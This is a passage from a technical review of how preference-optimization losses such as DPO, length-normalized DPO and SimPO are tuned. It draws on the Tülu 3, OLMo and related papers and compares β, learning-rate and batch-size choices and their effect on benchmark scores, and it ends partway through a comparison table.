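Lambert and colleagues concluded from these runs that length-normalized DPO performs best, since no other method beat the starting model. Length-normalized DPO also had six runs, while SimPO and PPO had two each and plain DPO had one. Its best run scored 57.3, but the six averaged 54.1, which is the expected score of one run picked at random from them. Plain DPO scored 55.2 on its only run.

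When both losses are trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 5e-7, the length-normalized loss scores 46.8 at β = 2, 53.4 at β = 5, 55.2 at β = 10 and 55.7 at β = 15, while plain DPO scores 55.2 at β = 0.1. For answers of UltraFeedback's average length, the four normalized settings correspond to plain DPO with β of about 0.007, 0.016, 0.033 and 0.049. Ordered by this effective β, with plain DPO's 0.1 last, the scores rise and then level off near the starting model's score, as one would expect if the effective β mattered and the normalization did not.

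The plain DPO run used the β, learning rate and number of epochs from Tülu 2, which Ai2 had also used for its first OLMo model (*OLMo*, 2024). The sweep therefore compared the previous generation's default with the best of six new settings, and it omitted the obvious control, plain DPO for one epoch.

That control would probably have gained less than 3.9 points, because a β of 0.1 already restrains long training more than a normalized β of 5 does. Plain DPO needed 2.1 points to match the length-normalized version, so it might or might not have caught up. An even fairer test would include plain DPO at a β of about 0.016. Ai2 only needed a setting that worked, and the sweep did find a length-normalized one.

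The main argument against PPO is the machine time it needs. Its better run scored 55.5, slightly above plain DPO. In a later comparison on other data, PPO again scored close to DPO, but this time below it, though Lambert and colleagues had trained the reward model only once and had not tuned it. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

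The two SimPO runs used values of β and γ/β that Meng and colleagues had published for Llama 3 models. The runs differed in both settings, so the 1.1-point gap between them can't be attributed to either one. With a batch size of 128, each SimPO run took only about 500 steps, a quarter as many as the best length-normalized run, yet did far more harm. Training for too many steps is therefore an unlikely cause, but the learning rate may have been too high.

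### From the sweep to the final settings

The final Tülu 3 recipe is length-normalized DPO with β = 5, one epoch, a batch size of 128 and a linear learning rate schedule with warmup over the first 10% of steps. The peak learning rate is 5e-7 for the 8B model and 2e-7 for the 70B model.

The batch in the final 8B run is four times as large as in the length-normalized runs of the sweep. The dataset is also roughly four times as large, at 271,000 prompts according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The final run therefore takes about 2,100 steps, close to the 2,000 steps of the best run in the sweep, though Lambert and colleagues don't give this as a reason for the larger batch. Copying "one epoch, batch size 128" to a dataset the size of UltraFeedback gives only 500 steps.

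For the 70B model, Lambert and colleagues followed the common practice of lowering the learning rate and raising the batch size for larger models. They checked the learning rate with six runs on two data mixes. A full search would have required a lot of compute, since one final 70B run used 64 GPUs for 19 hours.

| Data | 1e-7 | 1.5e-7 | 2e-7 | 5e-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 1 | 71.06 | 71.12 | 71.17 | 72.74 |
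| Mix 2 | not reported | not reported | 74.35 | 71.14 |

The best learning rate depends on the data. On Mix 1, which includes UltraFeedback, 5e-7 scores highest by 1.6 points, and the three lower rates are practically tied. On Mix 2, the best 70B mix, 2e-7 scores highest by 3.2 points. Using 5e-7 on Mix 2 would have lowered the score by more than most of the improvements that papers on preference losses report. Lambert and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and part of it could be noise, since they ran each combination of rate and mix only once. If Mix 2 was larger, the same learning rate would also have moved the model further.

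The ranking of the two data mixes depends on the learning rate. Mix 1 scores 1.6 points higher at 5e-7, but Mix 2 scores 3.2 points higher at 2e-7. This is a problem for studies that rank datasets at one fixed setting. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five preference datasets using Ai2's training code and held all training parameters constant to make the comparison fair. On a Llama-3.1-8B model, Tülu 3's data averaged 53.96, and the runner-up, a dataset called ORPO, averaged 52.09. That 1.9-point lead is smaller than the swing that a change of learning rate produced at 70B. Tülu 3's data also came first on a Qwen model, which makes the ranking more believable, but constant settings can still favour some datasets over others.

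### How a beta of 5 spread

Alrashed (2024), in *SmolTulu*, applied the Tülu 3 recipe within weeks to SmolLM2, a model from Hugging Face with 1.7 billion parameters. Alrashed kept β = 5 and the single epoch, and changed only the learning rate and batch size. One version used 8e-7 with 12 pairs per batch, the other 5e-7 with 32. (The paper prints the formula for plain DPO, in which β = 5 would be extremely restrictive, but states that it used the length-normalized loss.)

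Alrashed describes each setting by the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Because the number of steps per epoch is inversely proportional to the batch size, this ratio is proportional, for a given schedule, to the total learning rate applied per training pair in an epoch. The ratio is 17 times as high in the first SmolTulu version as in Tülu 3 8B, and 4 times as high in the second. The first version scored much better than the second on instruction following and mathematics, and Alrashed concludes that small models benefit from a high ratio on such tasks. But the two versions also had different supervised fine-tuning, and most of the difference in scores preceded DPO.

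| Test | 8e-7, batch size 12: before → after DPO | 5e-7, batch size 32: before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.0 → 67.7 (+6.7) | 47.8 → 56.6 (+8.8) |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 51.6 (+2.6) | 42.8 → 44.7 (+1.9) |
| ARC (science questions) | 51.0 → 51.5 (+0.5) | 55.6 → 57.1 (+1.5) |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 61.5 → 61.1 (−0.4) | 67.5 → 64.2 (−3.3) |

The DPO stage raised IFEval scores more in the version with the lower ratio, and GSM8K scores by about the same amount in both. These runs give little support for a higher ratio in DPO, whatever its effect in supervised fine-tuning. Alrashed acknowledges that the starting model may influence the outcome and that settling the question would require tests starting from several SFT models.

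For its next models, Ai2 kept the recipe and searched over the learning rate. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports a search over five rates from 5e-7 to 1e-6 for the 7B and 13B models, with 1e-6 best for the 7B model and 8e-7 for the 13B. For the 32B model, Ai2 searched from 8e-7 to 2.5e-6 and chose 2e-6. That is twice the 7B rate and ten times the rate for Tülu 3 70B, contrary to the rule that larger models need lower rates. DPO raised average scores by 4.5 points for the 7B model, 5.4 for the 13B and 7.1 for the 32B. The tuning section doesn't list β among the settings searched. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trains the 7B SFT model on part of its official preference data, uses the length-normalized loss with β = 5.

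*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than Llama 3.1. Geng and colleagues later trained the same 7B SFT model with rates no higher than 5e-7 and a batch size of 32. Their model averaged 55.0, against 54.8 for the official version. They used different preference pairs, so this isn't a direct test. But if OLMo 2 kept Tülu 3's batch size of 128, the learning rate per pair (the rate divided by the batch size) is twice as high at 5e-7 with batches of 32 as at 1e-6 with batches of 128. A claim that a model needs a high learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the amount of data.

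*Olmo 3* (2025) has the widest spread of learning rates. The 7B Instruct model used 1e-6, while the two Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, used 8e-8 (7B) and 7e-8 (32B). All three used a β of 5. The two 7B models share a pretrained base, but their learning rates differ by a factor of more than 12. They also had different starting checkpoints and different data, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap.

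| Model | Chosen learning rate | Range searched |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 2e-7 | 1e-7 to 5e-7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1e-6 | 5e-7 to 1e-6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 8e-7 | 5e-7 to 1e-6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2e-6 | 8e-7 to 2.5e-6 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 1e-6 | not listed |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 8e-8 | not listed |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 7e-8 | not listed |

With length normalization, a fixed β restrains the whole answer less as the answer gets longer. On a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, β = 5 corresponds to 0.0005 in plain DPO, and a pair would need a total margin of roughly 5,900 nats before its gradient factor fell to 0.05. Training on long traces may therefore depend even more on a low learning rate and a short run to limit drift. This might help explain why the Think models needed such low learning rates, but no published sweep varies β on them.

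The Olmo 3 team treated dataset size as another hyperparameter. They found that more preference data did not always help and that stopping early mattered. All runs lasted one epoch, so a smaller dataset meant a shorter run, and the search covered the range below one epoch that Meng and colleagues left out. Geng and colleagues also found that a subset of their 264,806 pairs was usually slightly better than the full set. Both findings fit the early peak that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw a quarter of the way through an epoch.

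Olmo 3's development models became wordy even with length normalization, because they were trained on pairs whose chosen answers came from larger models, which tend to write longer answers. For chat data, the Olmo 3 team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They tried several cutoffs and chose the final Instruct model partly by weighing scores against answer length.

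Most developers of open reasoning models had skipped preference training. *Olmo 3* names Hugging Face's SmolLM3 as an exception and cites it as one precedent for pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's.

Outside Ai2's own models, β = 5 has become a rarely tested default. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports a search over three learning rates and three batch sizes for length-normalized DPO, with β fixed at 5. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, uses a DPO model trained from Olmo 3's SFT model with β = 5 and a learning rate of 1e-6. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses most of Tülu 3's test suite but keeps plain DPO instead of switching to the length-normalized version.

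### SimPO at lower learning rates

Geng and colleagues gave SimPO a better chance than the Tülu 3 sweep did. They mainly study data, and argue that a model can learn from a pair of weak answers as long as one is better than the other. They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as the chosen ones and answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. Length-normalized DPO raised the average over eleven tests from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 of Ai2's official DPO model. SimPO reached 62.4 on the same pairs.

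For SimPO they tried 32 configurations: two dataset sizes, four learning rates from 5e-8 to 3e-7, and four combinations of β and γ. Every learning rate was below the 5e-7 used in the Tülu 3 sweep. They varied the target margin much less. All four combinations have a γ/β ratio of 0.3 or 0.5, the same two ratios that Lambert and colleagues had used, although the best ratio can differ widely between models.

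SimPO again scored below DPO in Geng and colleagues' experiments, so they call their result consistent with Tülu 3, but SimPO's performance changed more than that description suggests. It lowered the starting model's score by at least 2.8 points in the Tülu 3 sweep and raised it by 5.2 points in theirs. Its gap to the best length-normalized DPO run shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0.

The data and the SFT model also changed, so better tuning is not the only possible reason. Length-normalized DPO also gained more, 6.2 points instead of 1.6, so the new pairs evidently helped both losses. The lower learning rates did not necessarily mean less training. If SimPO used the batch size of 32 that Geng and colleagues give for DPO, its runs took about 3,100 or 6,200 steps rather than 500. In that case, the learning rate times the number of steps was higher in most of the 32 configurations than in the Tülu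 3 runs. SimPO may have worked better with smaller, more numerous steps, or the data may have mattered more than the size or number of steps. Geng and colleagues don't say which configuration performed best.

Even so, the result greatly weakens Tülu 3's conclusion about SimPO. That conclusion was based on two runs with borrowed settings, which showed only that those settings failed on that model and dataset, not that the loss was unsuitable for Tülu models. A search of ordinary size found a version that works well.

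Seed selection may also explain part of the remaining point in DPO's favour. The two searches were of similar size, since DPO's four learning rates, two values of β and four dataset sizes also make 32 combinations. However, Geng and colleagues then ran DPO's best configuration with five random seeds and reported the best result, and they mention no such step for SimPO. On average, the best of five seeds scores 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.2 points, as in the OLMo 2 fine-tuning runs, choosing the best seed would add about a quarter of a point to DPO's score.

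Most of the remaining gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 28.4%, against 36.1% for DPO. The average gap over the other ten tests is only 0.3 points, and SimPO is ahead on four of them, including both coding tests. The AlpacaEval 2 result is odd because Meng and colleagues had reported SimPO's clearest wins over DPO on that benchmark.

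## Which losses are easier to tune

Most people can manage something closer to Tülu 3's two SimPO runs than to the 32 configurations that Geng and colleagues tried, so they need a loss that performs nearly as well at an ordinary setting as at its best one. Losses with the same best performance can differ a lot in how much they lose at ordinary settings.

### Three measures that can disagree

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure sensitivity:

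- Spread is the gap between the best and worst scores in a grid.
- Expected performance is the average best score from n settings picked at random. If the grid has N scores in ascending order, the i-th score is the best of n different picks with probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One pick gives the grid's mean, and N picks give its peak.
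- Step loss is the fall in score when one setting moves a notch away from its best value and the others stay put.

Here are invented scores for two losses at five values of β.

| | β = 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | Spread | One try | Best of two | Step loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss A | 10 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 49 | 42 | 42.4 | 51.0 | 1 to 2 |
| Loss B | 40 | 42 | 50 | 43 | 41 | 10 | 43.2 | 45.4 | 7 to 8 |

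A is four times as sensitive as B when measured by spread, but B is more sensitive when measured by step loss. B should give slightly better results for someone with a single run, but A should give much better results for someone with two.

Removing β = 0.01 from the grid reduces A's spread to 3 and B's to 9. The expected result of one try is then 50.5 with A and 44.0 with B, and A is ahead on every measure. The losses have not changed, but the grid no longer includes a value at which A fails. Giving both losses the same range of β does not make the comparison fair if only one of them is length-normalized.

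### The largest direct comparison

Ahrabian and colleagues aimed to measure expected rather than peak performance. They fine-tuned Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it on preference pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness. The test prompts came from HH-RLHF, which covers similar topics but comes from a different source. Prompts from a released model's users would also come from a different source than its training data. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers.

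| Loss | β | γ | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | none | 5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 1.0 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5 | none | 6 |
| SimPO | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 24 |

The experiments covered these combinations with one and three epochs and several learning rates, always with 256 pairs per batch. They took about 86,000 GPU-hours, or two weeks of running a 256-GPU cluster non-stop.

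The three losses were nearly tied at their best hyperparameter settings. DPO's mean reward was 1.6, and the other two were within 0.05 of it. In direct comparisons between the best models, SimPO's answers won 51.1% of the time and DPO's 47.5%. That small lead may be partly luck, because SimPO's best model was chosen from almost five times as many settings. SimPO's answers were also 23% shorter than DPO's, and its KL divergence from the SFT model was 21% lower.

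DPO's performance fell more than SimPO's when neither used its best hyperparameters. Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison with each loss's 75th-percentile run, which only a quarter of the runs in its grid outperform. DPO's share of wins against SimPO dropped from 47.5% to 44.3%. They call this decline sharp, though a drop of about 3 points is modest. Over the whole grid, both normalized losses had higher average scores than DPO.

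Part of this comes from the grids. DPO's β spans a factor of 50, length-normalized DPO's a factor of 3.5 and SimPO's only 2.5. For answers of 120 tokens, about the average length here, DPO's two highest values correspond to a normalized β of 36 and 60, at least ten times the highest value tried with the length-normalized loss. Many DPO runs never improved on the SFT model, which is to be expected when β is that high and the learning rate is low. SimPO's grid did not come close to the β of 0.1 at which SimPO collapsed in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Length-normalized DPO can look fragile too when the range of β is wider and training lasts three epochs, as in Tülu 3, where its six runs were spread over more than 10 points.

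Comparing runs at a similar effective β gives better support for normalization. At β = 0.01, equivalent to a normalized β of about 1.2, some DPO runs scored very well, but scores varied more with learning rate and epochs than at any higher β. Length-normalized DPO had most of its best runs at β between 1 and 2, where scores varied less. The width of the grid can't explain this difference.

Ahrabian and colleagues recommend starting with SimPO, with β of 1.0 or 1.5 and γ near 1.2. These settings give a target margin of 0.8 to 1.2 nats per token, whereas the best setting Meng and colleagues found for Mistral-Instruct gave a margin of 0.12. For plain DPO, Ahrabian and colleagues consider β = 0.05 the best compromise between quality and stability. They would still choose length-normalized DPO where drift could damage the model's other abilities, but they did not test those abilities.

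The study covers one model and one kind of data. It scores answers only with a small reward model that was already outdated when the paper appeared, and it caps every answer at 256 tokens, so it doesn't show what happens in longer ones. It is the best evidence available on this question, but I would not apply its results to mathematics or long reasoning.

In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied one setting at a time on Mistral-7B-Base and measured MT-Bench scores. DPO scored fairly well at β = 0.01 but much worse at the other values, sometimes below the SFT model. SimPO improved on the SFT model as they varied either β or γ. But Zephyr, which was also trained with DPO from the same base model, improved on MT-Bench at β = 0.1 after about twelve times as many updates. A measurement of DPO's sensitivity to β therefore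 applies only to the training length used.

### Adjusting beta during training

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, start from an experiment with dialogue data. When the two answers in a pair were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a small Pythia model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected answers with ones from a weak SFT model, making the pairs easier, a higher β helped. So they set β anew for each batch:

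β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α · (M − M₀)]

M is the batch average of β₀Δ, and M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches. Suppose β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and the running average corresponds to a margin of 10 nats. Then β is 0.13 for a batch that averages 15 nats and 0.07 for one that averages 5. The method also drops a fifth of the pairs in each batch, mostly those with unusual margins.

The gradient formula doesn't support the stated aim of updating boldly on close pairs and cautiously on easy ones. At a margin of 5 nats, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.07 shrinks the update, because the weight β·σ(−βΔ) falls from 0.038 to 0.029. In a one-epoch run the model sees each pair only once, so no later benefit makes up for the smaller update. Adam doesn't cancel the change, because its averages span many batches.

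β-DPO keeps β₀ as a setting and adds α, the share of pairs to drop and the momentum of the running average. The case for the trade is that the new settings may be more forgiving. Wu and colleagues tried nine values of α from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that an adjusted β beat a fixed one throughout, with the best results between 0.6 and 1.0. The best share to drop was 30% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 50% for one with 410 million, and they advise tuning it.

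On the larger model, the full method raised the win rate from 51.5% to 57.1%. Adjusting β accounted for 3.7 points of the gain and dropping pairs for 1.9. Some of this may be noise. When M₀ was fixed instead of averaged, the win rate was 53.4% at M₀ = 0, 54.0% at 1, 53.9% at 3, 55.6% at 5, 53.2% at 7 and 56.8% at 10, which follows no obvious pattern. With M₀ = 10 and α = 0.6, the printed formula would make β negative for an ordinary batch, and training would then favour the rejected answers, so the code must differ from the formula.

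Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, reran β-DPO as a baseline. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, it won 57.6% of comparisons with DPO. On HelpSteer3, it won about 25% with a 1-billion-parameter model and under 9% with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the larger model's answers were more than twice as long as DPO's. Their version uses Δ rather than β₀Δ in the rule for setting β. With their settings, a batch 5 nats below the running average has its β cut from 0.05 to the floor of 0.001, while the printed formula would cut it only to 0.0475. This difference could explain the low win rates on HelpSteer3, but β-DPO was also unstable in a separate test of 20 DPO variants.

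Wu and colleagues got poor results when they set β separately for each pair. On a mixture with 40% easy pairs, the win rate was 16.8%, against 29.2% for a fixed β and 34.9% for one β per batch. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found a way to set β for each pair, called ε-DPO. They estimate how well the model would separate the two answers in a pair if training had used a slightly lower or higher β. They do this without extra training, by moving the model's logits a little further from the reference policy's to imitate a lower β, or a little closer to imitate a higher one. If separation improves steadily as β falls, the pair uses β/(1 + ε). If it improves steadily as β rises, the pair uses β/(1 − ε), and otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

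For small ε, differentiating the softmax shows what this test amounts to. A lower β separates the answers better when

Δ > K_w − K_l

where K_w and K_l are the KL divergences from the reference policy, summed over the token positions of the chosen and rejected answers. If the two sums are similar, ε-DPO lowers β on pairs with a positive margin and raises it on pairs with a negative one. β-DPO does roughly the opposite, since larger margins raise its β. Both papers report gains over DPO, so the direction of the adjustment is probably not what produces them.

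With ε = 0.01, a pair's own β changes by only 1%, which hardly affects its update, but the changes to the shared β add up. If 60% of pairs lower β and 40% raise it, then after 500 steps β is at 61% of its initial value for ε = 0.005, 39% for 0.01 and 16% for 0.02. In practice, ε-DPO is a schedule for β, and ε sets how fast β changes. The user still has to choose ε and the initial β, and the effect of ε depends on the number of steps.

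### Fixing or removing beta

SimPER, a loss from 2025 that Liao and colleagues use as a baseline, has no β, no γ and no reference policy:

SimPER loss = −exp(log π(y_w|x)/|y_w|) + exp(log π(y_l|x)/|y_l|)

Each term in the loss is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If the chosen and rejected answers each have 300 tokens and their log-probabilities are −120 and −110, the means are 0.670 and 0.693, and the loss is 0.693 − 0.670 = 0.023. The gradient weights each answer's average log-probability by that answer's geometric mean, so a rejected answer affects the update less as it becomes less probable. The loss can't fall below −1, which limits how much widening the gap between the two means can reduce it.

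SimPER removes the tunable settings from the loss, but it still fixes a constant that could be varied, the multiplier applied to the average log-probabilities before taking the exponential. SimPER sets it to 1. A rejected answer's weight then drops to a tenth only after its average log-probability has fallen by 2.3 nats per token, so how far training lowers that probability depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of the run. Liao and colleagues found SimPER's training stability relatively limited.

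Their own method, RMiPO, is SimPO with a separate γ for each pair. It compares how much the prompt raises the probability of each answer. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is log π(y|x) − log π(y), where π(y) is the answer's probability without the prompt. If D is the chosen answer's value minus the rejected one's, then

γ = 0.3 + 1.3 · exp(−max(0, D))

The margin is largest, at 1.6, for pairs with D at or below zero, and falls to 0.36 at D = 3 nats. This is meant to keep training the model on pairs it can't yet distinguish by their relevance to the prompt, without letting stock phrases that are probable after any prompt skew the comparison.

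Liao and colleagues adapt γ rather than β, arguing that β merely rescales the gradient. But β also acts inside the sigmoid, where doubling it halves the target margin γ/β. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a β in a reasonable range, and they use 2.0. They take both limits on γ from SimPO's search range. Meng and colleagues had worked out that range on the same model families and dataset, so they had already done some of the tuning that RMiPO saves.

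Their comparison gives these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| β-DPO | 15.7% | 23.6% | 23.5% | 43.4% |
| ε-DPO | 22.0% | 35.6% | 26.0% | 46.4% |
| SimPER | 22.4% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 48.5% |
| RMiPO | 22.3% | 38.1% | 25.2% | 49.1% |

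The table's rows may not come from one set of experiments, so it may be weaker evidence for the newer methods than it appears. Liao and colleagues describe tuning every baseline, yet their Mistral results for DPO and SimPO match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, and β-DPO's two Instruct results match those in its own paper. Wu and colleagues counted β-DPO's 23.6% on Mistral-Instruct as a gain because their DPO model scored 21.0%, but it is lower than the 26.8% for DPO in this table.

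Tests with different limits on γ give more reason to doubt that the adaptive margin explains RMiPO's lead. When γ is confined to between 1.0 and 1.2, RMiPO is almost SimPO with a fixed margin, yet it still scored 36.9% on Mistral-Instruct and 47.5% on Llama-3-Instruct, well above SimPO's 32.1% and 44.7%. Letting γ range from 0.3 to 1.6 added only 1.2 and 1.6 points. Most of the lead over SimPO must therefore come from something other than the adaptive margin, most likely a difference in training or evaluation. The widest limits, 0 to 2, scored highest on both models, so the limits are another hyperparameter, though their effect is mild.

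### Learning a scale for each prompt

The method of Khorasani and colleagues uses human grades of how strongly a rater preferred one answer, from 1 to 3. Its best version builds on length-normalized DPO and uses

z = (β · d − τ · k) / q(x)

where d is the difference between the two average log-ratios, k is the grade, τ is the margin per grade, and q(x) is a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. Dividing by a large q makes the loss less sensitive to whether a pair falls short of its margin. On prompts where the labels are hard to fit, perhaps because raters disagree or the task is unclear, this should soften the pressure to fit them.

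To learn q, they split the prompts into five parts and train five pilot models, each on four of the parts. Each pilot scores the pairs it was not trained on. They then train a small network to predict, from the prompt, the scale that best fits the gaps between the pilots' margins and the graded ones. Finally, they freeze this network and train the final model.

They derive β from the data instead of searching for it, multiplying a plain DPO value of 0.05 by the median answer length. The median is 364.5 tokens for HelpSteer3, which gives a β of 18.2, and 272 tokens for HelpSteer2, which gives 13.6. This is a convenient way to convert a plain DPO value for use in the normalized loss, but the user must still choose the 0.05, as well as τ, the bounds on q and the strength of a penalty that keeps q near 1.

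On HelpSteer3, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as judge, the method won 65.3% of 800 comparisons with DPO, while SimPO won 58.9%. The learned scale seems to help. The same loss with q fixed at 1 won 56.6%, and the learned version beat the fixed one in 57.7% of direct comparisons (95% interval, 54.3% to 61.0%). This interval reflects variation from the choice of prompts but not from the training seed, since each model was trained with only one seed.

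It is much less clear whether the method is easy to tune. Khorasani and colleagues tested two versions of the loss without length normalization, using a 1-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2. They varied the learning rate from 1e-6 to 5e-6 and the training length from one epoch to two. Win rates against DPO ranged from 50.0% to 60.3%. Changing τ from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 lowered the win rate from 60.3% to about 54%. The test used only 224 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is too large to show whether the method is robust.

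### A setting removed or a setting replaced

| Method | What it sets automatically | What the user still sets in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | β for each batch | β₀, α, share of pairs dropped, momentum |
| ε-DPO | β for each pair | initial β, ε |
| SimPER | nothing | nothing |
| RMiPO | γ for each pair | β, lowest and highest γ |
| Uncertainty-normalized margins | scale for each prompt | β, τ, bounds and penalty on the scale |

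DPO has one hyperparameter in its loss, β, and SimPER has none. The others have two or more. They can still be easier to tune than DPO if almost any value of the added hyperparameters works, but showing this requires plotting expected performance against the number of runs, with the same compute for every loss. Wu et al., Liao et al. and Khorasani et al. compare chosen configurations instead.

Such a comparison depends heavily on compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the five pilots took 1,133 updates in total and the final model took 150. The pilots' updates would be enough for seven more DPO runs of 150 updates each. Khorasani and colleagues list no hyperparameter search for DPO, which they ran with β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 1e-6. The fairest comparison would be between their method and the best of eight DPO runs, which they don't report.

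All five methods require tuning the learning rate. Liao and colleagues searched learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6 for RMiPO and SimPER, as they did for the baselines. Someone who switches from DPO to SimPER no longer has to tune β, but still has to find the learning rate and decide when to stop training.

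## Whether gains over DPO survive equal tuning

Papers on new preference losses almost always report a gain over DPO. A sceptic can explain many of these gains with a short argument:

Premise 1: Papers often compare the new loss with a poorly tuned DPO baseline.

Premise 2: When both losses get equal tuning, the gap closes.

Conclusion: Many published gains come from tuning and not from the new loss.

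Cho suspects that DPO's own success, too, came from some mixture of luck, hyperparameter tuning and randomness. The post describes this as a "nagging feeling" and includes no experiment to support it.

Whether gains over DPO survive equal tuning depends a lot on what "equal" means. A comparison can give two losses the same number of runs, or the same value of β, and still favor one of them if the search covers only that loss's best settings.

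### SimPO's case at its strongest

Meng and colleagues warned that earlier researchers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines, and they tuned all eight of the losses compared with SimPO. Many of the DPO variants then showed no advantage over DPO, but SimPO did. In every setting, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.6 to 4.8 points above that of the best of the eight.

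| Setting | DPO | Best of the eight | SimPO | DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 17.4% (R-DPO) | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% (R-DPO) | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 18.2% (DPO) | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% (R-DPO) | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

SimPO also beat DPO on Arena-Hard in all four settings, though the gap on Llama-3-Instruct was smaller than the margin of error. The two had identical MT-Bench scores in every setting with GPT-4 as judge, but MT-Bench is poor at separating similar models.

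Later runs on Google's Gemma-2-9B-it gave similar results. DPO reached 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while SimPO scored between 71.0% and 72.4% at three learning rates, so its lead did not depend on a single rate. On Arena-Hard the two methods scored about the same, with 58.9% for DPO and 58.3% to 59.1% for SimPO. The best SimPO model ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, up from 36th for the starting Gemma model, but this comparison does not include DPO.

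The hyperparameter search had more chances to find a good configuration for SimPO than for DPO. If Meng and colleagues tried every combination in their ranges, they tested 12 configurations of DPO (three values of β and four learning rates) and 48 of SimPO (two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates).

### What the extra tries add by luck

Extra tries tend to raise the best score even if all the configurations are equally good, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. With normally distributed noise, the best of 12 independent scores is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 48 is 2.23 above it. SimPO's 36 extra tries would therefore raise its best score by about 0.6 standard deviations on average.

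Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points for AlpacaEval 2. At 0.6 standard deviations, the extra tries would add about 0.8 points, or 1.7 if the noise is doubled to allow for chance in training as well as in the test. SimPO's smallest lead over DPO is 3.8 points. For luck alone to produce that lead, the standard deviation would have to be 6.3 points, and two runs of the same configuration would then typically differ by 7. The extra tries probably add less than 0.6 standard deviations, because neighbouring configurations produce similar models and all of them answer the same 805 questions.

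The number of configurations tried doesn't explain SimPO's lead. R-DPO, the variant with a length penalty, also had 48 configurations, yet it trailed SimPO by 3.6 to 4.8 points. SLiC had 64 and scored below DPO in every setting.

A search can also help by finding settings that really are better. Here the grids covered different ranges of β, which a count of runs doesn't show. After conversion to the same scale, every β tried for SimPO was below the lowest tried for DPO and R-DPO. Pan and colleagues later found DPO's best settings for Base models in that lower range, so SimPO may have won partly because its grid covered values that DPO's missed.

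### Eight losses under one search

Testing this requires a new search over a wider range of β. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran one for eight losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. For their chat experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then trained them on UltraFeedback for one epoch with a batch size of 128, the same steps Meng and colleagues had followed for their Base models. The search covered at least six values of β for each loss, from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO, and up to four learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6.

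DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise losses, which use separate terms to push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. Most of the eight use DPO's log-ratio as the score. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

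These results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and the MT-Bench judge was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of its best three runs | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8% | 26.2% | 19.0% | 5.31 |
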